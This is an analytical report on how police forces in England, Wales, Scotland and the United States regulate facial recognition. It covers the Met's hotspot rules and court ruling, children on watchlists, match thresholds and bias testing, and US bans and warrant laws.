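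To find crime hotspots, the Met divided London into a fixed grid of hexagons with 200-metre sides in September 2024. Analysts score each hexagon on the number of crimes there over three years, the harm those crimes did (measured with the Cambridge Crime Harm Index), and the number of days on which crime occurred. They then adjust the score for the surrounding hexagons, so that offences just over the boundary still count. A hexagon can be a crime hotspot if either its crime rate or the rate at which its crime is rising is in the top 25% for the local police command.

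Since the Met ranks each hexagon only against others in the same command, every part of London has hotspots, including the safest. A hexagon can qualify in either of two ways, so more than a quarter of them may do so. The rule about access routes then extends the area much further:

Area of one hexagon ≈ 0.10 square kilometres

Area of the hexagon plus everything within 300 metres of it ≈ 0.75 square kilometres

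One isolated hotspot can therefore allow cameras across an area about seven times its own size, although the cameras must stand on an access route and neighbouring zones overlap. This helps explain why the claimants' expert, Martin Utley of University College London, estimated that the hotspot rules allowed cameras in 85% of the Met's area. After the Met objected that much of that land was unsuitable, a further calculation gave a figure of 62%.

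### Why the High Court upheld the policy

On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. The claimants had argued that the policy left officers so much choice that it did not count as law under Article 8, or under Articles 10 and 11, which protect free expression and assembly. Holgate and Farbey asked whether the policy allowed arbitrary decisions, meaning ones that depend on an official's whim or bias. A broad power can pass that test if clear rules govern its use.

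Utley's percentages did not help the claimants. The judges refused to admit his reports because he had studied one part of the policy and left out the other conditions that a deployment must meet. Even if his figures were right, they would show only that the Met had chosen a broad definition of a hotspot. A rule allowing cameras wherever crime is in the top quarter permits them in many places, but it does not let officers decide for themselves what counts as a hotspot.

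The claimants also argued that the Met could pick almost any crowded street. But crowding is not a criterion in the Met's policy. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges accepted evidence that quiet areas can qualify as hotspots while many busy ones do not.

The claimants had a better argument about the Met's rule that it can identify a hotspot from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience". They said the last of these let officers rely on hunches. The judges read the phrase as the accumulated knowledge of the whole organisation. They also pointed to the chain of command, in which an officer must apply in writing, with assessments of the effect on the community, equality and data protection. A more senior officer decides, and a commander on the ground can stop the operation at any time.

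The barrister who led the case had also represented Bridges. In 2019 he listed five safeguards he thought the law required, including a reasonable suspicion that a wanted person might be at the location and a limit to serious criminals. This time he named no specific safeguard that was missing, which the judges found significant.

The judges' reasoning is persuasive on the question they had to answer, since the Met's policy is far more precise than the one South Wales Police had in 2020. But they assessed the policy as written, and counted its compulsory proportionality assessment as protection against arbitrary decisions without examining how officers carry it out. William Page, writing for the legal blog Inforrm, points to a sign that practice may differ from the policy. The claimants noticed that two deployments had watchlists of identical size, which suggested that officers had reused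 a list instead of building a new one for each place. The judges accepted that this might have happened, but held that it concerned how the policy was used, not whether it was lawful.

### What nobody asked the court to decide

The claimants accepted that the police have the power to use live facial recognition. They did not argue that the Met's use was unnecessary or disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether scanning millions of people is a reasonable way to find a few thousand. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks*, also stress that the court considered only narrow questions. The court expressly declined to weigh the technology's merits, although Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, called the result an important victory for public safety.

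The claimants did not rely on the equality duty either, although Thompson is Black and fears that the police send cameras disproportionately to areas with large Black communities. A court found in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached that duty. Under the Met's policy, officers should consider whether a deployment will affect one group more than others. Inforrm doubts that this is enough to prevent a discriminatory choice of location, and calls the lack of an equality duty claim a missed opportunity.

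The judges also refused to consider what would happen if the police upgraded ordinary CCTV cameras to recognise faces. After its Croydon trial, the Met planned to add fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Big Brother Watch urged the force to wait for Parliament to legislate.

Carlo's evidence included comparisons with Sweden, Germany and Scotland. The judges ruled it inadmissible because it had no bearing on whether the Met's policy was clear enough. The ruling is legally correct, but it limits what anyone can learn from lawsuits. A judge checks one force's policy against a legal minimum and has no reason to ask whether another force's policy works better. Bridges and Thompson led forces to write clearer rules but did not show which rules produce fewer wrongful stops. The Met's experience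 cannot show this either, because the force raised its match threshold the same summer it rewrote its policy.

Thompson intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal on the day of the judgment. Unless a higher court overturns the ruling, other forces have a model that they know a court has accepted. If they copied the Met's policy for that reason, forces would become more alike through imitation rather than learning.

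### The same child on different watchlists

Forces differ most clearly in how they use facial recognition on children. In December 2025, Wilding and Dathan reported in *Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12* that under-18s had appeared on watchlists at least 1,600 times, according to six forces' responses to freedom of information requests.

| Force | Under-18s on watchlists | Which under-18s the force says it includes |
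|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | An average of 105 on each of nine watchlists; no total available | Those an authorising officer approves; nobody under 13 |
| South Wales | 632 since 2022, six of them under 13 | High-risk missing children, and those wanted on a warrant or for high-risk offences |
| Bedfordshire | 22 across four deployments | Only those wanted for the most serious arrestable offences; nobody under 13 |
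| Hampshire and Isle of Wight | 8 across four deployments | Suspects in serious crimes and high-risk missing children |
| Essex | No count, only the number of watchlists that included children | Not stated |
| Suffolk | No count, only the number of watchlists that included children | Some aged between 13 and 18 |

The total covers only four forces, because Essex and Suffolk supplied no figures. Nine Met deployments averaged 105 entries each, or about 945 in all, and the other three forces add 662, for a total of about 1,607. More than half of the known total therefore comes from nine of the Met's several hundred deployments, and the true number of entries is probably far higher. Nobody can tell how many children the entries represent, because a teenager on all nine Met lists is counted nine times.

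The Met said that under-18s made up less than 1% of the people on its watchlists. If that was true of the nine deployments, those lists held more than 10,000 people on average. Longer lists produce more false alerts, and the College advises forces not to make a list excessive for its purpose.

The forces' rules lead to different results for two hypothetical 15-year-olds, a boy suspected of shoplifting and a missing girl at high risk. The Met could put the boy on a watchlist at a hotspot for theft if the local command was looking for him and an authorising officer approved. South Wales Police says it would not do so unless a court had issued a warrant or the offence was high-risk, and Bedfordshire would not do so at all. The Met, South Wales and Hampshire could all use their cameras to look for the girl, but Bedfordshire could not, because it restricts their use to serious offences.

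The forces made these statements to journalists, and their full policies may contain exceptions. But local conditions do not explain the contrast. A missing child is in as much danger in Luton as in Cardiff, and the arguments about searching for a 15-year-old shoplifter are the same in London as elsewhere. Bedfordshire might believe that the cameras should not target children except in the gravest cases, while South Wales might defend using them to find a missing 12-year-old. Neither force has to explain why its policy differs from the other's.

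The College of Policing says studies show that facial recognition software recognises children up to about 13 less reliably and more often confuses them with one another. It advises forces to take legal and technical advice before adding anyone under 13 to a watchlist. The Met and Bedfordshire exclude children under 13, while South Wales has listed six children under 13.

National guidance also caused some of the inconsistency in the records. The College asks forces to document whether a watchlist contains anyone under 18. Essex and Suffolk record only yes or no for each list, which satisfies the wording, while South Wales counts the children. If the College had asked how many there were and why they were included, the six forces could have compared their practice. None of the forces broke down the reasons for including children, so even the four that supplied numbers cannot show how many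 were suspects and how many were missing.

### Scotland's single force

Scotland merged its eight regional police forces into one, Police Scotland, in 2013. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 created an independent commissioner to write a statutory code of practice on biometric data. The code took effect in November 2022, and police must have regard to it. Scotland has one force and one set of rules with a basis in statute, so the treatment of a child can't vary between forces.

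However, a statutory code is not always more precise than a police policy. The Scottish code covers fingerprints, DNA and images, and consists mostly of general principles such as necessity and proportionality. It has nothing as specific as the Met's hexagons. Having a single force avoids inconsistency within Scotland, but it also means that Scotland has to compare its results with those of forces in England, Wales or abroad to learn from variation.

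### The planned national law

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office asked whether the seriousness of a crime should determine when the police may use facial recognition, and whether some uses should need approval from a senior officer or an independent body, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. At present, a force's own officers approve its deployments.

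The Home Office received 1,261 completed online forms and 588 emails in response to its consultation, which it did not treat as representative of the public, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Many respondents wanted a specific law, though for different reasons. Big Brother Watch's main complaint, in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), is that the technology has spread among forces and private companies without specific legislation. The legal charity JUSTICE asked for a regulator that could investigate forces, compel them to disclose information, issue compliance notices, seek injunctions and publish its decisions. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* described the existing rules as too complex and hard to interpret.

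The Home Office had promised an answer within 12 weeks and took 38. On 4 November 2026 it announced a plan for a statute, a binding code and a regulator that could seek injunctions. The plan covers other public bodies in England and Wales as well as the police. The government intends to put it in a Police Reform Bill, consult the regulator on the code and write a separate code for businesses. The Home Office also wants independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, which would address part of what the claimants in Thompson left out of their case.

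Under the proposed law, the police could use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be present in an area. Bridges's barrister asked for a similar test in 2019, but with a threshold of reasonable suspicion or real probability. A wanted person could be present on almost any busy street in a large city, so if the bill uses the "could be present" wording, it may permit nearly everything the Met does now. If it requires a real probability, officers would need evidence about each place, and hotspots might not qualify without it.

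William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, raised this gap among others on 17 November. He asked how necessity and proportionality would be tested, which rules would be in the statute and which in the code, who would judge whether a particular technology works and is acceptable, and whether the regulator would have enough money. His own office shows why funding matters, since the biometrics part of his post had been vacant for almost a year when he started work on 1 November 2025, as Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reported. Forces were rapidly adopting live cameras during much of that time.

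A power to compel information may do more for consistency than the injunction. An injunction can stop a force that breaks the rules, but it would not help a regulator discover that Essex does not count the children on its watchlists. The Home Office has not yet defined what the new body could demand or inspect.

### What could stay local

A national code could remove useful differences between forces' rules along with pointless ones. The Met's hotspot test, for example, suits a dense city. In a rural county, most hexagons might have no recorded crime in three years, so the top quarter could include one with a single theft. A rural force would need a different test, and a national rule that suited both places might be too loose to restrain either force.

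Local rules can also change faster. The Met replaced its policy six months after deciding to review it, whereas the government took 11 months just to move from a consultation to an outline. A statute that fixed every detail would be slow to correct if one turned out to be wrong. The courts also do not require rules so rigid that officers cannot adjust them to avoid an unjustified intrusion.

For this reason, Gikay (2026) proposes a layered system in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*. An Act would set out the general rules, oversight and main safeguards, and secondary legislation, which ministers can amend more easily, would cover specific technologies. Forces could still choose which streets and priorities to focus on within those limits.

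These arguments support local choice over where cameras go and perhaps which offences matter most, but not over how to count children, whether to publish the count, or the minimum age for a watchlist. Local crime does not make a number harder to record in Suffolk than in South Wales. Common definitions would make local variation more useful, because outsiders could compare the results.

The government seems less keen on variation between forces. *New inquiry* (2026), which Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened on 25 November, reports that ministers have criticised "patchy adoption" of technology across forces and want a new National Police Service to buy it centrally. If that happens, forces could have the same equipment before they have the same rules. As of 17 November, the government had not introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament, so any force that started using live facial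 recognition cameras then still had to write its own policy.

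## How forces set the match threshold and what differences result

A force must choose a match threshold as well as decide who goes on its watchlist and where it can place its cameras. In Essex, the authorising officer, normally a superintendent, sets a minimum threshold for each deployment. Under the procedure Essex Police (2026) updated in April, the officer ordinarily starts at or above the value at which testers have found no bias, but may go lower if they write down a full rationale. South Wales Police allows the same exception in almost the same words.

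### What a few points on the scale do

Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 40 of them are on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives error rates for such a crowd, based on a test of the software that Essex uses. The testers reused the video from Mansfield's study, in which 401 recruits made almost 4,000 passes, and ran it against a list of 180,000 custody images. They estimated the false-positive rate for shorter lists by assuming that it is proportional to the list's length.

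| Threshold | Wanted people found, of 40 | False alerts, list of 18,000 | False alerts, list of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 38 | 120 | 12 |
| 50 | 37 | 53 | 5 |
| 55 | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| 60 | 35 | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| 63 | 33 | fewer than 5 | fewer than 1 |

With the longer watchlist, raising the threshold from 45 to 55 misses two more wanted people and spares about 100 passers-by a false alert. Raising it again to 63 misses another two or three and spares fewer than 20 more passers-by. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to stop an innocent person than to miss a suspect, which no test can determine.

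The College of Policing suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 faces in most operations, which allows 100 false alerts in this crowd. With the longer list, a threshold of 45 breaks the limit, but 50 meets it even though 53 of the 90 alerts would be wrong. With the shorter list, every setting in the table meets the limit. The limit hardly restrains the police in practice. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by Essex Police's authorising officer, reports that the force's cameras scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments. The limit would have allowed more than 2,500 false alerts, and the force recorded four.

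The average also hides differences between groups. At a threshold of 50 with the list of 18,000, the software would wrongly flag about 1 person in 1,900 overall but about 1 Black woman in 375, which is well outside the limit. With the list of 1,800, the rate for Black women falls to about 1 in 3,700. The laboratory therefore judged the software at this threshold unfair with the larger list and fair with the smaller one.

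False alerts also do not fall on people at random. At a threshold of 55, the recruits set off seven false alerts against the full list of 180,000, and all seven came from three people. The laboratory's rates by group imply that one Black woman set off five of them in ten walks. A rate such as 1 in 57,000 is an average over a crowd, and a person who closely resembles someone on the list runs a much higher risk each time they pass a camera.

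### 0.64 in London, 55 in Essex

The Met has used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024 and had a minimum of 0.6 before that, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. South Wales Police also uses 0.64. Essex has used 55, on a scale of 1 to 100, since August 2024. The article treats Essex's threshold as lower, but 55 may not be equivalent to 0.55 on the other forces' scale, so Essex may not be much laxer.

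The Met and South Wales use NEC's software and Essex uses Corsight's, and each company calculates similarity in its own way. The National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. They can be compared only by their results on the same faces, which Mansfield's test of NEC's software for the laboratory (2023) makes possible. The trade publications ID Tech Wire and Biometric Update described how NEC's results changed with the threshold.

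| Result in the laboratory's tests | NEC (Met, South Wales) | Corsight (Essex) |
|---|---|---|
| Software identifies 89% of the recruits on the list | 0.60 | 55 |
| No false alerts | 0.64 and above | 61 and above |
| Significant racial gap in false alerts | 0.58 and below | 50 and below |
| Setting the police use | 0.64 | 55 |

Essex's threshold of 55 therefore works much like 0.60 on NEC's scale, the Met's old minimum. Essex's setting is looser than the Met's, but by less than a direct comparison of the two numbers would imply. If a national rule set the threshold at 0.64 for every force, Corsight's software would find fewer than 83% of the people on its list instead of 89%. If the rule set it at 0.55, NEC's software would run at a threshold where testers found a significant racial gap.

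Essex Police has confused the threshold scales of different software. In an earlier impact assessment, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts even across demographic groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In its 2026 assessment, the force acknowledges that a threshold is specific to the software.

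In live use, Essex has had a lower rate of false alerts than the Met despite its looser setting, about one in 650,000 faces against one in 250,000. Its watchlists average about 2,000 people, while the Met's appear to be several times longer, which would account for the difference. At the laboratory's rate for a list of 1,800, Essex would have had about 45 false alerts, but it had four. One likely reason is that the laboratory deliberately made a third of its list Black and half of it female, and no white recruit set off a false alert at 50 or above. A whiter crowd and a mostly male list would produce fewer false alerts. Essex Police does not normally record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't tell how much of its low rate this explains.

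### Two tests of the Essex system

Essex Police, the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council commissioned two evaluations. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge carried out the first in February 2025. They sent 188 paid actors past the cameras on marked police vans during a real deployment in Chelmsford, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

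At the threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the actors on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women and was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. According to Essex's summary, if 100 Black and 100 white people on the list walked past, the cameras would pick out about ten more Black people than white people. Bland told the journalists that an offender who passes the cameras is therefore more likely to be caught if he is Black, and that this needs investigating. Such a gap means that the police enforce the law more effectively against one group than another, though it does not put innocent people at greater risk.

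False alerts were rare, but four of the six people the software misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. The Cambridge report called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If every actor had been equally likely to trigger a false alert, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time. Six cases are too few to measure a racial gap in error rates, but they do not fit well with the force's statement that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

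The National Physical Laboratory found no significant difference between groups in either kind of error at thresholds of 55, 60 and 63, though Essex's documents give the last threshold as 65. At 55, the software identified 89.3% of recruits, a far higher share than in Chelmsford. It identified 90.8% of Black and 87.6% of white recruits. Among men, the gap was larger, at 94.3% for Black recruits and 86.5% for white recruits.

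The difference between 51% and 89% probably has more to do with the cameras and street conditions than with the algorithm. The Cambridge team tested Essex's whole system in winter, while the laboratory tested only the software, on video that the Met and South Wales Police had recorded on bright summer days, with recruits whom it had asked not to look down at their phones. Even in that video, the identification rate ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the day and place, a statistically significant variation.

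Essex has some evidence of its own that the lower figure is closer to street conditions. After its first false alert, in Southend in October 2024, officers replayed the day's video with the threshold lowered to 40. The system had originally raised five alerts, one of them wrong. The replay produced four more, and the faces appeared to match people on the list, though the officers could not be certain. If all four new matches were right, the system had originally caught four of at least eight wanted people who walked past. The sample is tiny, but this is one of the few attempts by a force to count the people its cameras missed.

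The two tests' results on race are closer than they appear, because both found Black men the easiest to identify. They differ in the size of the gap and in whether it could be due to chance. Identification rates can vary more between groups when software finds only half the people it should than when it finds nearly everyone.

The laboratory also ran one broad test of whether the rates for the six combinations of sex and ethnicity varied more than chance would produce. It found no statistically significant variation, with a p-value of 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce at least that much variation about 15% of the time. But the gap between Black men and white men is 7.8 percentage points, and the published margins of error imply that chance would produce a gap this large between two given groups only about once in 500 tests. This is the largest of 15 possible gaps, which makes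 chance a likelier explanation, but even a strict correction for that leaves a probability of about 3%. More Black recruits took part on 28 July, the day with the highest identification rate, so the conditions that day explain part of the gap. The "not statistically significant" result means that the evidence was inconclusive, and Essex was wrong to treat it as reassurance that the groups fare equally.

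### The pause and the decision to stay at 55

Essex paused its deployments on 26 August 2025. Jennings says the immediate reason was three false alerts in nine days, while the force, in its account of the tests, attributes the pause to the Cambridge results. Both may have contributed.

The three false alerts show that a threshold does little to prevent some errors. On 18 August, officers had uploaded a very low-quality image that the system should have rejected. On 23 August, the image was reasonable and the match scored 55.19, so a threshold of 56 would have prevented the alert. On 26 August, the match scored 75.46, which is above any threshold the police have considered. The watchlist image, a side view of a missing child, had a file size well above the recommended minimum, and the person officers stopped looked very similar. Essex Police nevertheless tells the public that poor-quality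 images caused all its false alerts. It has since raised the minimum size of a face in a watchlist image to 100 pixels.

The public found out about the pause almost seven months later, in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published an audit of the force. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* matched the audit with the force's list of deployments, whose last entry was 26 August.

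Essex used the pause to take advice. Its supplier altered the software to reduce the gap in identification rates. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent panel that advises public services in the county, met on 20 November and urged the force not to ignore either study. It also suggested bringing the two research teams together to work out why their results differed. The force says it adopted the committee's recommendations, but its published list of steps taken does not include a joint meeting.

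The Cambridge researchers had suggested lowering the threshold. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against going below 50 unless the case was exceptional, and against going above 55 because that would miss dangerous offenders. A threshold of 51 was possible, but he doubted that finding 1.7% more wanted people would justify a 0.23% rise in false alarms.

The second number is misleading for Essex. At 50 with the 18,000 list, the software's total false-positive rate is about 0.05%, so a rise of 0.23 percentage points must refer to the test's full list of 180,000. Essex's lists are about ninety times shorter. In the crowd of 100,000, the rise would mean 230 more false alerts with the full list, but two or three with a list of 2,000. The gain would be less than one extra wanted person among the 40. Taylor's preference for 55 may still be right, but the choice was much closer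 than it looks from his figures.

A lower threshold would also have reduced racial disparity in identifying suspects but increased it in falsely flagging innocent passers-by. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 narrowed the gap in identification rates between Black men and white men from 7.8 to 4.5 percentage points. With the longest list, it also raised the false-positive rate from 0.83% to 10.24% for Black women, but only from zero to 0.24% for white women.

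Essex kept its threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update reported that in the next 22 deployments the cameras scanned about 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, none of them false matches, which led to 57 arrests. The alert rate was about 49 per 100,000 faces, up from about 14 before the pause. Different streets or watchlists could explain the increase, as could the changes to the software and cameras. If the software did change much, neither test fully describes the system that Essex now runs, even at the same threshold. This also affects Kent Police, which shares the software and a joint policy with Essex.

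### Fixing error rates instead of scores

A common rule for forces with different software would have to specify results, such as a maximum false-positive rate for whichever demographic group has the most false alerts, at the watchlist length the force uses, and a minimum true-positive rate. Tests of each force's software would then determine its threshold. Among the settings in the laboratory's tables, the College's limit of 1 in 1,000, applied to Black women, would require Corsight users to choose 55 with a list of 18,000 but would permit 45 with a list of 1,800. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require 55 with the short list and a threshold above 60 with the long one. Forces with longer lists would have to accept missing more of the people on them, which would give them a reason to leave off marginal names.

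Critics usually object that such rules are hard to apply, because an inspector can read a score off the screen in a van but can't observe an error rate. The laboratory could deal with this by publishing the lowest permitted threshold for each combination of product version and list length. Officers would still work with a single number, and it would mean the same thing in Essex as in London.

Proving that a system meets the standard is harder. At a threshold of 55, the estimate for Black women depends on the one recruit whom the software kept misidentifying, and the true rate could plausibly be three times higher. That higher rate would be about 1 in 400 with a watchlist of 18,000, which clearly breaches the College's limit, but about 1 in 3,700 with Essex's lists, which meets it. A rule should therefore require evidence that each group's rate is below the limit. The laboratory's present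 criterion accepts any difference that is not statistically significant, so a product can pass more easily when fewer people take part in the test.

The rule would also need to specify which test counts. The laboratory's replay is best for comparing products, because every product processes the same faces. It cannot detect a badly placed camera, and poor placement may be why Essex found half of the actors rather than nine in ten. Sending volunteers through a force's own deployments, as the Cambridge team did, would detect that problem. Either test would need repeating after a significant software update.

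Clear reporting would also help. On its website, Essex puts the chance of a false alert at less than 0.2%, "equating to" fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure comes from the list of 180,000 and the one in 57,000 figure from the list of 1,800. The same page reports more than 108,000 faces scanned in 76 deployments, while the impact assessment reports almost 2.6 million for the same number of deployments.

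### A national threshold that lasted a month

The Police National Database avoids the problem of different scales because every force searches the same collection of about 19 million custody photographs with the same Cognitec software. The police chiefs could therefore set one threshold for the whole country, which they briefly made stricter in 2024.

The Home Office had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software in the winter of 2023. The results were much more lopsided than those for the live systems. At a threshold of 0.8, searching 180,000 images for people who were not among them, the software wrongly returned a candidate at these rates:

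| Person in the photograph | Searches that wrongly returned a candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% |
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| White women | 0.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At a match threshold of 0.7, the software wrongly returned a candidate in 71.6% of searches for Black women. At 0.85, the overall rate of such errors fell to 0.2% and the differences between groups were too small to be significant, while the software still found 97.4% of the people in the database. Wrong matches put at risk the people whose custody photographs are on file.

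The laboratory cautioned that raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group but spreads the remaining ones less evenly, so a rule about the ratio of false match rates between groups could discourage a change that benefits everyone. It also noted that the mix of people whose photographs the police submit can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match each month. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit,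 and the council reversed its decision the following month.

The forces had counted all leads, including wrong faces. If the new threshold was 0.9 and the system performed the same on police photographs as on the laboratory's, searches would find 92% of the people who were in the database and return nobody else. A 14% return rate would then mean that about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. At the old setting, those searches would account for only about 15 points of the 56% return rate. The other 41 points, almost three-quarters of the leads, would have been wrong.

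However, crime-scene images are often worse than the laboratory's, and a poor image of the right person gets a lower score. A strict threshold would then remove many correct matches too, and the forces' complaint would have more merit. The council could have tested this by sampling the lost leads and checking how many had led investigators to the right person. It had only a month of results when it changed its mind.

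The laboratory's report came out on 4 December 2025, the same day the Home Office opened its consultation on a new law. The ICO published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) a day later. In it, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, about 14 months after the police chiefs did. She called this disappointing, given that her office regularly met the Home Office and the police.

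The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and did better only at lower thresholds, so the police probably search at 0.8 or below. In that range, the software wrongly returns a candidate for at least one in ten Black women who are not in a database of 180,000. The real database is about a hundred times larger, which gives each search many more chances of a false match.

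The Home Office relies on operators and investigators to catch these errors. By November 2025, forces had not told the council of any wrongful arrests from searches of the database, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. The ministry has also bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run without significant differences between groups. Updating the existing software might have helped sooner. The database ran version 5.5 when the supplier, Cognitec, had reached 5.9, and the company told Biometric Update that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

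The episode suggests that a single national rule is not necessarily stricter than 43 local ones. The council's members are the chief officers whose staff run the searches, so the people the rule restrained could also get it withdrawn. They noticed the lost leads at once. The people the rule protected did not know that their photographs had come up in a search, and the regulator that might have spoken for them did not know there was a decision to make. Essex, acting alone, stopped its cameras for more than seven months over a gap that one of its two tests found inconclusive. The comparison is not quite fair, because one force gives up much less by pausing its cameras than the whole country does by losing thousands of leads a month. But it suggests that a national threshold needs someone other than its users to defend it.

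The government's planned regulator could do that if it had the power to set error rates and see the settings. It could not enforce a limit on false matches without knowing the threshold, which the Home Office will not disclose.

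## City bans and state limits in the United States

City councils and state legislatures write many of the rules on police facial recognition in the United States, whereas police chiefs write most of them in England and Wales. The American rules take five main forms: a ban, council approval for each surveillance tool, a warrant requirement, a limit to listed serious crimes combined with notice to defendants, and a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone. Most of these rules concern retrospective searches, because American police mostly use the technology after a crime.

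### San Francisco's ban

San Francisco was the first major American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. Its council, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8–1 for the ban in May 2019, according to The Register's *San Francisco votes no to facial-recognition tech for cops, govt* (2019). The ordinance, *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019), makes it unlawful for a city department to obtain, keep, access or use the technology or any information from it. Its definition includes any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person by their face, so the ban covers a single search of old mugshots as well as live cameras.

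The ordinance's ban does not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. Officers who receive a match they didn't request do not violate the ordinance if the department logs the match in an annual report. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt an investigation by certifying in writing that they need a particular tool. They must also explain how the ordinance would obstruct their work, or declare that giving this explanation would obstruct it.

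The city later narrowed the ban. The current code, hosted by American Legal Publishing, prohibits facial recognition only "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Departments may also own devices with built-in facial recognition if they cannot delete it and do not use it, which would include many ordinary phones. Read literally, the new wording no longer covers a match that another agency produces on its own system, even if a city officer requested it.

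Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the city's ban to a licence-plate reader that misidentified Denise Green's car as stolen. Six officers stopped her and forced her to her knees at gunpoint, and the city paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits. The police had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. The supervisors declared in the ordinance that the danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits", but they had no local facial recognition results to weigh. Researchers also cannot use San Francisco to measure what is lost under a ban, because crime figures from before 2019 do not show what the police could have done with the technology.

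### Approval for each tool

Most of the San Francisco ordinance covers surveillance technology other than facial recognition, such as licence-plate readers and drones. A department that wants a new tool must first write an impact report. A city technology committee then drafts a policy for the tool, holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and the Board of Supervisors votes. The department must report every year on how it used the tool and include crime statistics that help the supervisors judge whether it worked.

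The impact report must also summarise other governments' experience with the tool, including its effectiveness, failures and abuses. Few rules on police technology require this. The city had modelled its approval process on that of Berkeley, across the bay, and a Berkeley council paper soon proposed adopting the city's ban (City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019)).

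The approval process was slow. Five years after the ordinance passed, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors was still amending it to deal with existing tools that had no approved policy. In March 2024, voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new tool for a year before they submit a policy for it. They can then keep using it unless the supervisors vote the policy down, whereas the original ordinance required the supervisors' approval before the police could start using a tool. Proposition E left the ban on facial recognition in place.

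### Warrants in Montana and Utah

Montana's 2023 law allows facial recognition but requires officers to get a warrant before searching. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, they need probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in an image committed a serious crime, was its victim or witnessed it. In an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, they may search first but must obtain a warrant within 24 hours. To identify a missing or dead person, they need only a court order, which has a lower standard of proof. They may not use a sketch as the search image.

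Montana Legislature's *44-15-103. Definitions* (2025) defines a serious crime as a violation of any of 28 listed provisions or a similar crime elsewhere. All 28 come from the part of the state's criminal code on offences against people, so robbery qualifies and ordinary theft does not. The law's sponsor told the Missoula Current that its main effect was to prohibit continuous surveillance, which under the statute includes scanning stored video, as well as live cameras, for faces on a list. ID Tech reported that many of Montana's local police forces were not yet using facial recognition when legislators were drafting the bill, but several lobbied to keep the option.

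In *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, Laperruque (2025) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, argues that every state should require a warrant for facial recognition searches. He reasons that most police searches start from a photograph of someone committing a crime, which already provides probable cause. A warrant requirement would therefore add little work for honest investigators, but it would stop officers from identifying everyone at a protest. He criticises Montana for allowing searches for witnesses, because one assault at a march could justify identifying dozens of people who stood nearby.

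The privacy argument for requiring a warrant is strong, but a warrant does little to prevent mistaken identity. Before the software returns a name, the judge decides whether the person in the picture probably committed a crime, so the warrant is valid even if the software then returns the name of an innocent lookalike.

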